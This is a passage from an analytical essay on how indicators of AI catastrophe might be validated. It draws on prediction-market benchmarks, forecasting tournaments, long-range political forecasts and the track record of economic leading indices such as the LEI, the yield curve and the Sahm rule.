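The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing the resolution time at random would have given 0.007, since prices are always moving. Using hindsight to choose the moment of the largest price change in each window would have given 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, although the team did not correct for running eight tests. The other five models did not beat it by a statistically significant margin.

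A score of 0.016 bits is only 2 percent of the roughly 0.80 bits of uncertainty in a market at 24 percent, and random timing would produce nearly half of that score. Superforecasters in the conditional trees study expected a similarly small share, 1.2 percent of the maximum, from the near-term questions. Scores rose with the models' general capability (r = 0.90), so newer models may do better, but they are hard to test on the same markets because their training data may include the answers.

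The benchmark also includes a check that uses real outcomes instead of prices. Dai and colleagues asked three other models to forecast the market questions, first without help and then with one proposed question and its answer. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. With Opus 4.6's questions, the average score fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

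That is a real improvement, and questions from all eight models helped at least a little. But the models whose questions moved prices most were not always the most helpful. GPT-5.4 came third on price movement, yet its questions hardly helped the forecasters. Dai and colleagues found that many of its highest-scoring questions were about public announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will eventually happen. Across the eight models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the improvement in Brier score was 0.65, which could be due to chance with so few models.

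### How the resolution rule changes the score

In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and a market opened on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 generated a question on whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market price rose from about 24 to 43 percent. The Opus question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, and the DeepSeek question scored 0.002 bits.

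A few extra words in the resolution rule removed nearly all of the measured information. Yet when the window opened on 21 October, the two questions were almost equally worth asking, since police would have to arrest a suspect before charging them. The stricter question scored badly because its answer arrived after the news that mattered. Similarly, an indicator of AI risk that waits for an official finding or a court judgement may be easy to settle yet add nothing to what people already know.

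Such differences are common. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of very similarly worded questions that different models had written about the same market. Where both questions set a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed in 84 percent of pairs. In almost a quarter of the similar pairs, one question resolved yes and the other no.

Asking whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline is also a poor strategy. About 64 percent of the proposed questions resolved no because the event had not happened in time, and these answers tended to move prices very little. The experts in the conditional trees interviews also favored striking, improbable events.

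### A price is also a belief

Prices are better evidence than a forecaster's guess about their own future opinions, because prices reflect what traders did with money at stake. But prices still depend on what traders believe, so they can move with an indicator that predicts nothing if enough traders trust it.

Dai and colleagues rely on this belief being reasonable, and for their markets it mostly is. The prices had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.195 for the best model forecasting on its own. Prices were also the same, on average, before and after a question resolved, as they should be if traders aren't making predictable errors. These results don't show that any particular price move was justified, or that the proposed question caused it, since other news may have come out on the same day.

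A stricter test leaves out beliefs and fills in the barometer table by comparing the answers to the proposed questions with the final outcomes. The proposed questions resolved yes 32.4 percent of the time when the market's event eventually happened and 29.5 percent of the time when it did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the difference of 3 percentage points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap was 11 or 12 points for the three best models, but none of the three results was significant by itself.

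This test probably understates how informative the questions were, because it treats a yes answer as evidence that the market's event will happen. One market was about whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, and Opus 4.6 wrote a question about whether the group would appeal a court ruling in its dispute with its label. An appeal would presumably have made a performance less likely, so the question could have been a good indicator and still have lowered the model's result.

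None of these checks would work for a question about 2100. Traders who misjudged the Louvre market lost money within weeks, which gave them a reason to be careful and moved money to people with better judgement. A market on human extinction would not pay anyone for most of a century, and those who had bet on extinction could not collect. Its price might react strongly to news about AI, but losses would not gradually drive out traders who react to the wrong news. CruxBench therefore needs ultimate questions that resolve soon, even though its instructions to models use nuclear safety in 2050 as their example.

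CruxBench also leaves the scores from the previous section largely untested. The models chose questions but did not predict how far each answer would move the price, the kind of prediction McCaslin and colleagues collected from people. A direct test would be to ask forecasters for VOI scores on a few hundred short market questions and see whether the high-scoring ones moved prices more.

A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using different combinations of scouting reports. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. Separately, they gave the same model all the reports and asked it to predict those disagreements.

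The predicted and actual disagreements had little in common. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive, while the actual forecasts disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To judge the overlap, Reber and colleagues mixed the two lists together and relabelled the items at random. The real lists overlapped less than the shuffled ones. This shows that the predicted and actual disagreements were about different kinds of question, although some matched. The same was true of other models and of questions about world events. The result concerns disagreement among a model's own forecasts, not reactions to news, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on people. But people who name cruxes in an interview do much the same task, and there is no obvious reason to assume that they do it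 well.

### Does being right about 2025 make someone credible about 2100?

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. Using track records has improved accuracy on short-horizon questions, but Sarma and colleagues describe extending the method to long horizons as an open problem. The best evidence on that problem comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

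The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast near-term and long-term questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. AI experts gave extinction from AI a much higher probability than superforecasters did. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

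The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' accuracy on those 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
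|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

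The data can't show that short-run accuracy is unrelated to judgement about the long run. There are only 38 questions, and they are not 38 independent tests. On each of the four AI questions in the table, for example, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent. But one cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, probably explains most of each result. If it explains all four completely, they are worth about as much evidence as one result, and the ratio is only between two and four.

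Luck makes any real relationship harder to detect. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Suppose lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores and luck for the rest. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, the expected observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and a study of this size would fail to find a significant result about half the time. The figure of a quarter is invented, but 38 overlapping questions can't measure skill very precisely.

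The participants were also similar in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Good and bad forecasters may differ in their long-run judgement even if no difference appears among people who are all fairly good.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and slow-moving trends, which continued. In such a period, a forecaster can score well by being generally reluctant to predict change. That reluctance would also lead to low estimates of extinction risk, whether or not those estimates are correct.

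Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero would be very weak evidence about the indicators themselves. It would mean that the answers do not show whose view of 2100 to trust, but they could still give everybody a reason to change their minds. Neither group thought an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025 was likely, so anyone in either group who saw it as a sign of danger had good reason to become more worried.

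Some of the tournament's questions were poor indicators for a different reason. Avital Morris, in a post written with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often gave similar forecasts on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. If both groups expect the same events by 2030, the outcomes will not show which group is right about 2100. The questions about AI benchmarks were somewhat better, because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. But someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

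The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight, a much shorter extrapolation than one to 2100.

### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Very few forecasters have made numerical predictions that can be checked 25 years later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines some from the files of an older project. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. All of these forecasts had resolved by 2022.

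The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" forecaster always predicts the share of cases in which the event later happened, a share nobody could have known at the time.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
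| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Error rises with the forecast horizon in every row, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate is therefore more informative. On borders, forecasters' error was a third lower than the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were no better than the base rate at five years, when almost nothing had happened, but had half its error at 25.

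Another measure, which does not depend on how often events happen, is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' score fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

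Accuracy therefore doesn't decay at one fixed rate. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that the rate depends on how regular the causes of an event are. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know which countries have both. Borders, however, change for many different local reasons. If he is right, the prospects for forecasting an AI catastrophe depend on whether its causes are more like those of nuclear proliferation or those of border changes, and there are no past cases from which to find out.

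The study is small, as its authors stress. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. They gave probabilities in steps of a tenth, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Only three of the listed countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so results for most other subjects would probably be worse.

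The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over periods of up to 100 years. This is the closest the study comes to a question about catastrophe. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the first ten years and 11 percent for the first 25, compared with 13 and 18 percent from the others. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists and the others gave almost the same averages for longer periods, 29 and 30 percent for 50 years and 40 and 42 percent for 100 years. Knowing which group had been more accurate up to 2022 would therefore hardly change anyone's estimate for 2097.

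The ranking also depended on a single event. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear attack had happened before 2007, the specialists scored worse than everyone else. Whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability will look like the best forecaster until it happens. For such questions, the team recommends logarithmic scoring, which penalizes giving a tiny probability to an event that happens much more heavily than the Brier score does.

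Forecasters' expectations about the spread of nuclear weapons were nearly unrelated to their estimates of the risk of nuclear war, even though proliferation seems an obvious indicator of that risk. Those who expected more countries to acquire weapons did not give significantly higher estimates of the chance of war at any horizon.

### Whether people update as they said they would

A VOI score assumes that once an indicator resolves, a person will move to the probability they named in advance. Checking this requires asking the same people before and after it resolves. LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts, has begun to repeat its questions, which makes part of this check possible.

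LEAP asked its panellists in its first wave (summer 2025) and again in its eighth (April and May 2026) how important AI would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

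So views moved, and the superforecasters came closer to the experts. We can't tell whether the views moved as planned, because the first wave did not ask anyone what would change their mind or by how much. The scale also measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous.

The individual answers show how difficult a proper test would be. Over the nine months, 74 percent of the panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 percent moved up by more than one level, and 11 percent moved down by more than one. Since they had all lived through the same AI news, some of these large moves in opposite directions probably came from people answering afresh without remembering their first answer. Variation of this size could easily hide the effect of an indicator that someone expects to shift their view only slightly.

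Comparing people with each other would help. Suppose 200 panellists each say how much a certain event would raise their estimate of the risk, and the event then happens. If their answers were accurate, those who predicted large increases should raise their estimates more, on average, than those who predicted small ones. A general shift in the panel's mood would affect both groups and largely cancel out. Morris describes a plan to ask XPT participants to revise their long-run forecasts after seeing the short-run results, which could supply such data.

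LEAP's eighth wave provides a suitable event. Panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Nearly all of the progress that the panel expected by December had already happened. If the panellists had also said in April how such a result would change their estimates of catastrophe, the institute could now check whether those estimates changed as they had predicted.

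### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters work harder when someone will score them, but no one can score them against outcomes that won't be known in their lifetimes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring them against other forecasters instead. An organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more for a closer prediction.

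The idea is that the best way to predict what a group of careful, well-informed people will say is to work out the right answer. This holds only if everyone expects the others to make the effort. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Any of these is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious work, the only safe choice is to do it too.

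Reciprocal scoring has passed one experimental test. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to be scored against outcomes, against other forecasters or not at all, using questions that did resolve. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes, but the difference was not significant, and its forecasters spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources.

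In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They largely agreed, and produced a ranking of the policies during the pandemic. This showed that the method is practical, but could not directly show that the estimates were right, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

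Reciprocal scoring can make people think harder about 2100, but it can't reveal a mistake that both groups share, and it gives anyone who has noticed the mistake a reason to keep quiet. A superforecaster in 2022 might have privately thought AI had a 30 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. If the prize had been for matching other superforecasters, who gave it 2.3 percent, an honest answer would have cost that forecaster money. To address this, the paper proposes recruiting forecasters whose past accuracy makes a shared bias unlikely. But that accuracy comes from short-horizon questions, so the proposal works only if skill carries over to long-horizon ones.

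Private information raises a similar difficulty. Someone who knows an important fact has an incentive to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to know it. This is less of a problem in larger teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Those assumptions are reasonable for an obscure news article. They don't hold for a secret inside an AI company, because each person's chance of learning it is far below 10 percent and the chances aren't independent.

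The XPT asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at this task put the risk at 0.4 percent, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood the opposing arguments best, which would make their low estimates more credible.

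A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. The typical participant gave a low estimate, so this assumption would lead someone with a low estimate to predict the group's answers well and someone at 32 percent to predict them badly, regardless of which of them was closer to the truth.

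## How economic leading indices are tested on past outcomes, and why they fail

The United States has had twelve recessions since 1948, enough for economists to check warning signs against them. In early work of this kind, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) went through nearly 500 statistical series in 1938 and picked 21 as the most trustworthy signs of a recovery. The best-known index in that tradition is the Leading Economic Index (LEI), which the Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes monthly for the United States.

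### Building the index

The LEI combines ten monthly series. Four come from manufacturing: average weekly hours and three measures of new orders. Three are financial: share prices, a credit index, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the Federal Reserve's overnight interest rate. The other three are new claims for unemployment benefit, building permits and consumers' expectations.

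A series in a leading index should have turned before the economy did in most past cycles, with a fairly steady lead. It should also make economic sense as an early sign, come out promptly and not be too erratic. Building permits are a good example, since builders usually need them before they hire workers.

The most volatile series would dominate a plain average of the monthly changes, so the Conference Board weights each series in proportion to one divided by its standard deviation, the usual size of its monthly changes. In an invented index with two components, permits typically move by 3 percent a month and weekly hours by 0.5 percent. The inverses are 0.33 and 2, which scale to weights of about 0.14 and 0.86 that add up to one. If permits fall by 3 percent and hours by 0.5 percent, each lowers the index by about 0.43 percent.

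These weights depend on how steady a series is, not on how well it predicts recessions. Weights chosen for their predictive record can fit the past too closely, though ignoring that record seems wasteful.

### Deciding what counts as a hit

Scoring an index requires dates for past recessions. In the United States, the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee sets these dates by judging whether a decline was long enough, deep enough and spread across enough of the economy. It uses no numerical formula. The committee typically takes six to 18 months to announce a date, and did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

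Lead time also needs a definition, because users get less warning than an index's average lead suggests. The Conference Board puts the LEI's average lead at about seven months. Suppose the index peaks in December and the economy peaks in July. By a common rule of thumb, three monthly falls in a row signal a recession, so falls in January, February and March would give the signal. The March figure comes out after the middle of April, which leaves about three months of warning. The Conference Board itself uses a stricter rule, based on how far the index has fallen over six months and how many of its components are falling.

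James Stock and Mark Watson, two academic economists, published an unusually complete scorecard for an experimental index of their own. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, describe a model that turned seven leading series into a probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. They fitted it to data from 1959 to September 1988. On most of that period it performed as follows:

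| Probability given six months ahead | Months | Of which in recession |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 251 | 4 |
| 25–50% | 26 | 8 |
| 50–75% | 21 | 12 |
| 75% or more | 32 | 25 |

If a probability of 75 percent or more counts as an alarm, the index has 25 hits, 7 false alarms and 24 misses. Its positive predictive value is 78 percent, its sensitivity is 51 percent and its likelihood ratio is about 20, which would be excellent for any indicator of AI risk. Lowering the alarm level to 50 percent raises sensitivity to 76 percent but reduces positive predictive value to 70 percent.

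But the 49 recession months in the table come from only four recessions. Months within one recession are not separate tests, for the same reason that the four AI benchmark results in the forecasting tournament were not. Stock and Watson warn that there were too few turning points to calculate reliable error rates for predicting the start of a recession. They had also chosen the seven series using data from the same period.

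### Using the figures people had

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of most economic series and then revise it, sometimes for years. Backtesting an index on today's figures therefore uses information that nobody had at the time. Stock and Watson report that estimates of the annualized fall in US industrial production in October 1990 ranged from almost 11 percent in one release to 7.6 percent in a release two months later.

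Revisions are still large. According to *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, the latest annual revision lowered industrial production growth since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points. At the same time, a new estimate raised GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points. Neither number was available in October 2026 to someone judging whether the economy was weakening.

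The LEI also benefits from hindsight when its publisher, the Conference Board, changes the components, as it sometimes does. In 2012 the Board replaced the money supply with an index of credit conditions and recalculated the LEI's past values. The current figures for the months before the 2007 recession therefore include a component that the Board added after seeing that recession.

In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the index by making each month's forecast using only the figures available at the time. Earlier studies had used revised data, whether they fitted an equation to the whole history or fitted it to part and forecast the rest. With revised data, the index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production. With the original data, the improvement vanished, and a forecast from past production alone often did at least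 as well. McGuckin and Ozyildirim, researchers at the Conference Board, call the paper important and describe its result in the same way.

By contrast, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that the LEI had significant real-time predictive ability for growth in industrial production, one to six months ahead, between 1989 and 2009. It also criticises the popular shortcut of combining original figures for the index with final figures for production, because this hides the index's real predictive content. The two studies cover different decades and different versions of the index, so both may be right. An index can also help predict ordinary monthly growth, for which there are hundreds of observations, yet still be poor at warning of recessions.

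### The recession of 1990

In May 1989, Stock and Watson began publishing their experimental index monthly. For a year it did very well. Its estimate of the probability of a recession rose to 32 percent in March 1989 and then fell quickly, and none came that year. Its typical error in forecasting growth was half what it had been on the data used to build it.

A recession began in July 1990. In June, the model had put the chance of recession at about 5 percent for each month from August to the following February. In August it forecast that economic activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the next six months, but activity shrank at a rate of 7.3 percent. The model's measure of activity is more volatile than national output, so the error is equivalent to a little over 6 percentage points of output growth. In late October the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the model's forecast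 of nearly 4 percent growth and a 3 percent chance of recession in February. The older official index, which used much cruder weights, had fallen sharply in August.

Stock and Watson published a long investigation of the failure. They ruled out data revisions, which changed the forecasts by less than half a point because the model relied heavily on interest rates, which agencies do not revise. Using other definitions of a recession made little difference. They also built simpler indices from the same seven series, and these failed in much the same way.

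The remaining explanation was the choice of series. In the month before each of the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, ten-year Treasury bonds paid between 0.61 and 1.59 percentage points less than one-year bonds. This pattern, called an inverted yield curve, often means that the Federal Reserve has raised short-term rates to slow the economy. In July 1990, however, ten-year bonds paid 0.38 points more than one-year bonds. The model had been fitted to recessions that followed tight money, but the 1990 recession came with a collapse in consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Persian Gulf.

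This counts as a failure of the yield curve only if the permitted lead time is short. The curve had inverted in 1989, so it scores a hit under a rule that allows a year and a half. But the inversion had ended by the time a model built to look six months ahead would have needed to give a warning.

### Fitting many series to few recessions

Careful researchers can pick the wrong series because there are only a dozen recessions and many more series that might explain them. For example, a researcher might have records of 12 recessions and 12 calm periods, and 450 candidate series, none of which can predict a recession. Each series would randomly give a warning or no warning before each of the 24 episodes.

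Suppose a researcher tests 450 worthless series against 24 past episodes. A typical series is right 12 times, but about 1.1 percent of them, or five, will be right at least 18 times by luck. The researcher keeps those five and sounds an alarm whenever at least three of them signal a recession. If each is right three-quarters of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in about 90 percent of the past episodes, or 21 or 22 of the 24. Because the series are worthless, the index still has only a 50 percent chance of sounding an alarm before the next recession.

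Real series aren't random, so a real index should do better than this. But 450 is a small number of candidates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps hundreds of thousands of economic series online, and a researcher can try each one with several lags. Holding back the last few recessions as a test helps only if the researcher tests once, because adjusting the index until it passes fits it to those recessions too.

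Stock and Watson's results contain a real example. They compared several ways of forecasting growth six months ahead. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points at an annual rate:

| Forecast | 1962–1988, used for fitting | May–August 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The same growth rate every time | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 41 series, equal weights | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 41 series, weights fitted to the past | 2.2 | 7.0 |
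| Published index, seven series | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Rebuilt index without interest or exchange rates | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Fitting the weights of the 41 series cut the error on past data by almost half but barely changed the error in 1990. The published index did no better that year than a constant forecast.

The rebuilt index did much better, but it was built with hindsight. Stock and Watson started from 15 series, including several they had picked because they worked in 1990, and compared all 16,383 possible combinations of up to seven. The top-ranked combination would have put the probability of recession between 84 and 92 percent from July to October 1990. The same index would have given little warning of the recessions of 1969 and 1974, and only ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981. Tests on the earlier data could not have identified the right series in advance. When Stock and Watson checked the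 data up to 1988, none of the extra indicators significantly improved the model, including the few that later gave warning of the 1990 recession.

Different indicators were useful in the next recession, in 2001. Building permits and consumers' expectations had been among the few useful signs in 1990, when the yield curve was no help. Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?*, found that interest-rate spreads, share prices and unemployment claims predicted slower growth in 2001, but not how sharp the slowdown would be. Housing starts and consumer sentiment gave little or no warning. Replacing interest rates with housing data in an index after 1990 would therefore have made it worse at predicting the 2001 recession.

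### The recession that did not come in 2023

Between 2022 and 2024 three of the most trusted US recession signals went off, and no recession followed.

The LEI began falling in the spring of 2022. That July the Conference Board said a recession was likely around the end of the year. When it published *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* (2023), about 20 months into the decline, it expected a short recession in early 2024. The Board dropped the recession signal in February 2024. The economy grew by nearly 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024.

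The yield curve had an even better reputation. It is usually measured as the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month yield, and by that measure it had inverted before all eight recessions since 1968. It inverted again in the autumn of 2022 and mostly stayed inverted until December 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses this gap to estimate the probability of a recession a year ahead. In May 2023 its estimate was about 70 percent, the highest in four decades.

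The Sahm rule is meant to detect a recession soon after it starts so that governments can send out money quickly. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year, and signals a recession when the gap reaches half a percentage point. In May, June and July 2024 the published rates were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13. The previous year's low was 3.60, so the gap was 0.53, enough to signal a recession. By October the gap had fallen back below half a point, and the economy had kept growing.

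The US economy has mostly kept growing since. GDP dipped in early 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs, and then recovered. Econbrowser puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.2 percent, although employment has been much weaker than output and consumer spending was roughly flat over the latest two months. Over the same period the LEI barely moved. The Conference Board (2026) reported a fall of 0.1 percent in August, to 99.5, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026) reported no change the next month. The index's 2016 average is set to 100, so it was slightly lower than ten years earlier, even though the economy had grown a great deal.

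A recession in 2027 would not make the recession signals of 2022 correct. The average gap between US recessions since 1948 is about six years, so a signal that is allowed five years to come true would hardly ever be counted as wrong.

Defenders of these indicators have offered several explanations. Four of the LEI's ten components concern manufacturing, which makes up only about a tenth of the US economy, and after the pandemic people moved their spending from goods back to services. Households had savings from the pandemic, and many had fixed their mortgages at low rates, so higher interest rates hurt them less than usual. The yield curve may have inverted because investors expected lower inflation rather than a recession. Unemployment rose in 2024 partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, whereas in a typical recession it rises because companies lay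 people off.

All of these explanations are plausible, but they would be easy to invent afterwards. Two deserve more credit because the people behind the indicators gave them in advance. Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 dissertation linked the yield curve to growth, argued in January 2023 that its signal was probably false this time. Before her rule was triggered, Sahm warned that immigration might set it off. But if experts can overrule an indicator when it signals, a backtest of the indicator alone doesn't measure how well the experts will do. The Conference Board now overrules its own index. In July 2025 it reported that the LEI had signaled a recession for the third month in a row, but said it did not forecast one. It was right because of its economists' judgment, not because of the index.

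One false alarm lowers the yield curve's positive predictive value only from 100 percent (eight recessions in eight alarms) to 89 percent (eight in nine). The 2020 recession is a bigger problem, because although the curve had inverted in 2019, bond investors were not predicting a pandemic. If that hit is counted as luck, the curve has seven real hits in nine alarms, or 78 percent.

### Measurement without theory

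Tjalling Koopmans objected to the whole approach in "Measurement Without Theory" (1947), a review of a book on business cycles by Burns and Mitchell. He argued that nobody can measure everything, so the choice of series depends on some theory, and an unstated theory is harder to criticise. He also thought that a government could not predict the effects of its policies from regularities alone, because those effects depend on how consumers and companies behave. Robert Lucas later made the related point that such regularities may change once governments act on them. Finally, Koopmans argued that researchers can't judge whether a pattern is more than chance without a model of how the data arise.

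The usual reply is that prediction does not need a causal model. Sailors used barometers long before anyone could model a storm, and insurers set premiums for drivers without modeling each crash. Large economic models have also not been obviously better at forecasting than simpler methods. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared a leading model of the US economy with simple equations that predicted each series only from its own past values, and found that the equations often forecast better.

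The reply is sound as a point about forecasting, as long as whatever produces the outcome keeps working the same way. Insurers soon notice a change because they see thousands of crashes a year, but economists see a recession only every six years or so, and its causes may differ from those of the last one. Koopmans's argument is strongest when outcomes are this rare and their causes can change. Users with a theory might not have predicted the 1990 recession, but they would have understood that the yield curve mainly reflects monetary policy, and so would have had a reason to distrust the curve when the threat came from somewhere else.

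Composite indices combine many series because recessions have different causes, and their makers can drop a series that fails repeatedly without abandoning the method. This is reasonable, but it means that the current version of an index always has a good history, because its makers have removed whatever failed. A fairer record would list the signals each version gave after it was published.

### What could be backtested for AI

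An indicator of AI catastrophe can't have such a record. The economic evidence suggests how much to expect from one even so: the yield curve failed in 2022 after more than fifty years of recessions and a respectable theory behind it. Researchers could run similar tests on smaller harms that have happened repeatedly. Three candidates are:

- cyberattacks that cost at least $100 million, of which the most famous is NotPetya in 2017, with damage of about $10 billion;
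- failures of automated trading, such as the "flash crash" of May 2010 or the faulty program that cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012;
- emergency withdrawals of AI products after an accident, such as Cruise's suspension of its driverless taxis in October 2023.

Cyberattacks are probably the best of these because they are more numerous and companies and insurers have reasons to record the losses. Suppose the indicator is the best score by any publicly available AI system on a fixed set of hacking tasks. The researchers would first fix the minimum loss for an attack to count, the rise in the score that counts as an alarm, and a lead time of perhaps 12 months. Someone with no stake in the indicator should decide which attacks qualify, as the NBER's committee does for recessions.

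The researchers would then collect the scores that were available at the time. Developers and testers often rerun an old model with better tools and get a higher score, which is equivalent to a data revision. The tasks should date from before the attacks, since a test designed after a famous attack may fit that attack for the same reason that the LEI's credit index fits 2008. The researchers could set the alarm level using the earlier years, then count hits, misses and false alarms only once on the later years.

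The indicator would also have to beat a simple forecast based on past losses, a comparison that the leading index failed in Diebold and Rudebusch's test. This matters more for AI than for recessions. AI scores have risen almost continuously, and if cyber losses have risen as well, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other, just as losses would be correlated with the number of electric cars. The researchers should therefore test whether unusually large jumps in the score come before unusually large increases in losses. They could also compare industries, since a rise in AI hacking ability should do most harm where companies run old, rarely updated software. Economists who build warning systems for currency crises similarly pool data from many countries to get more cases.

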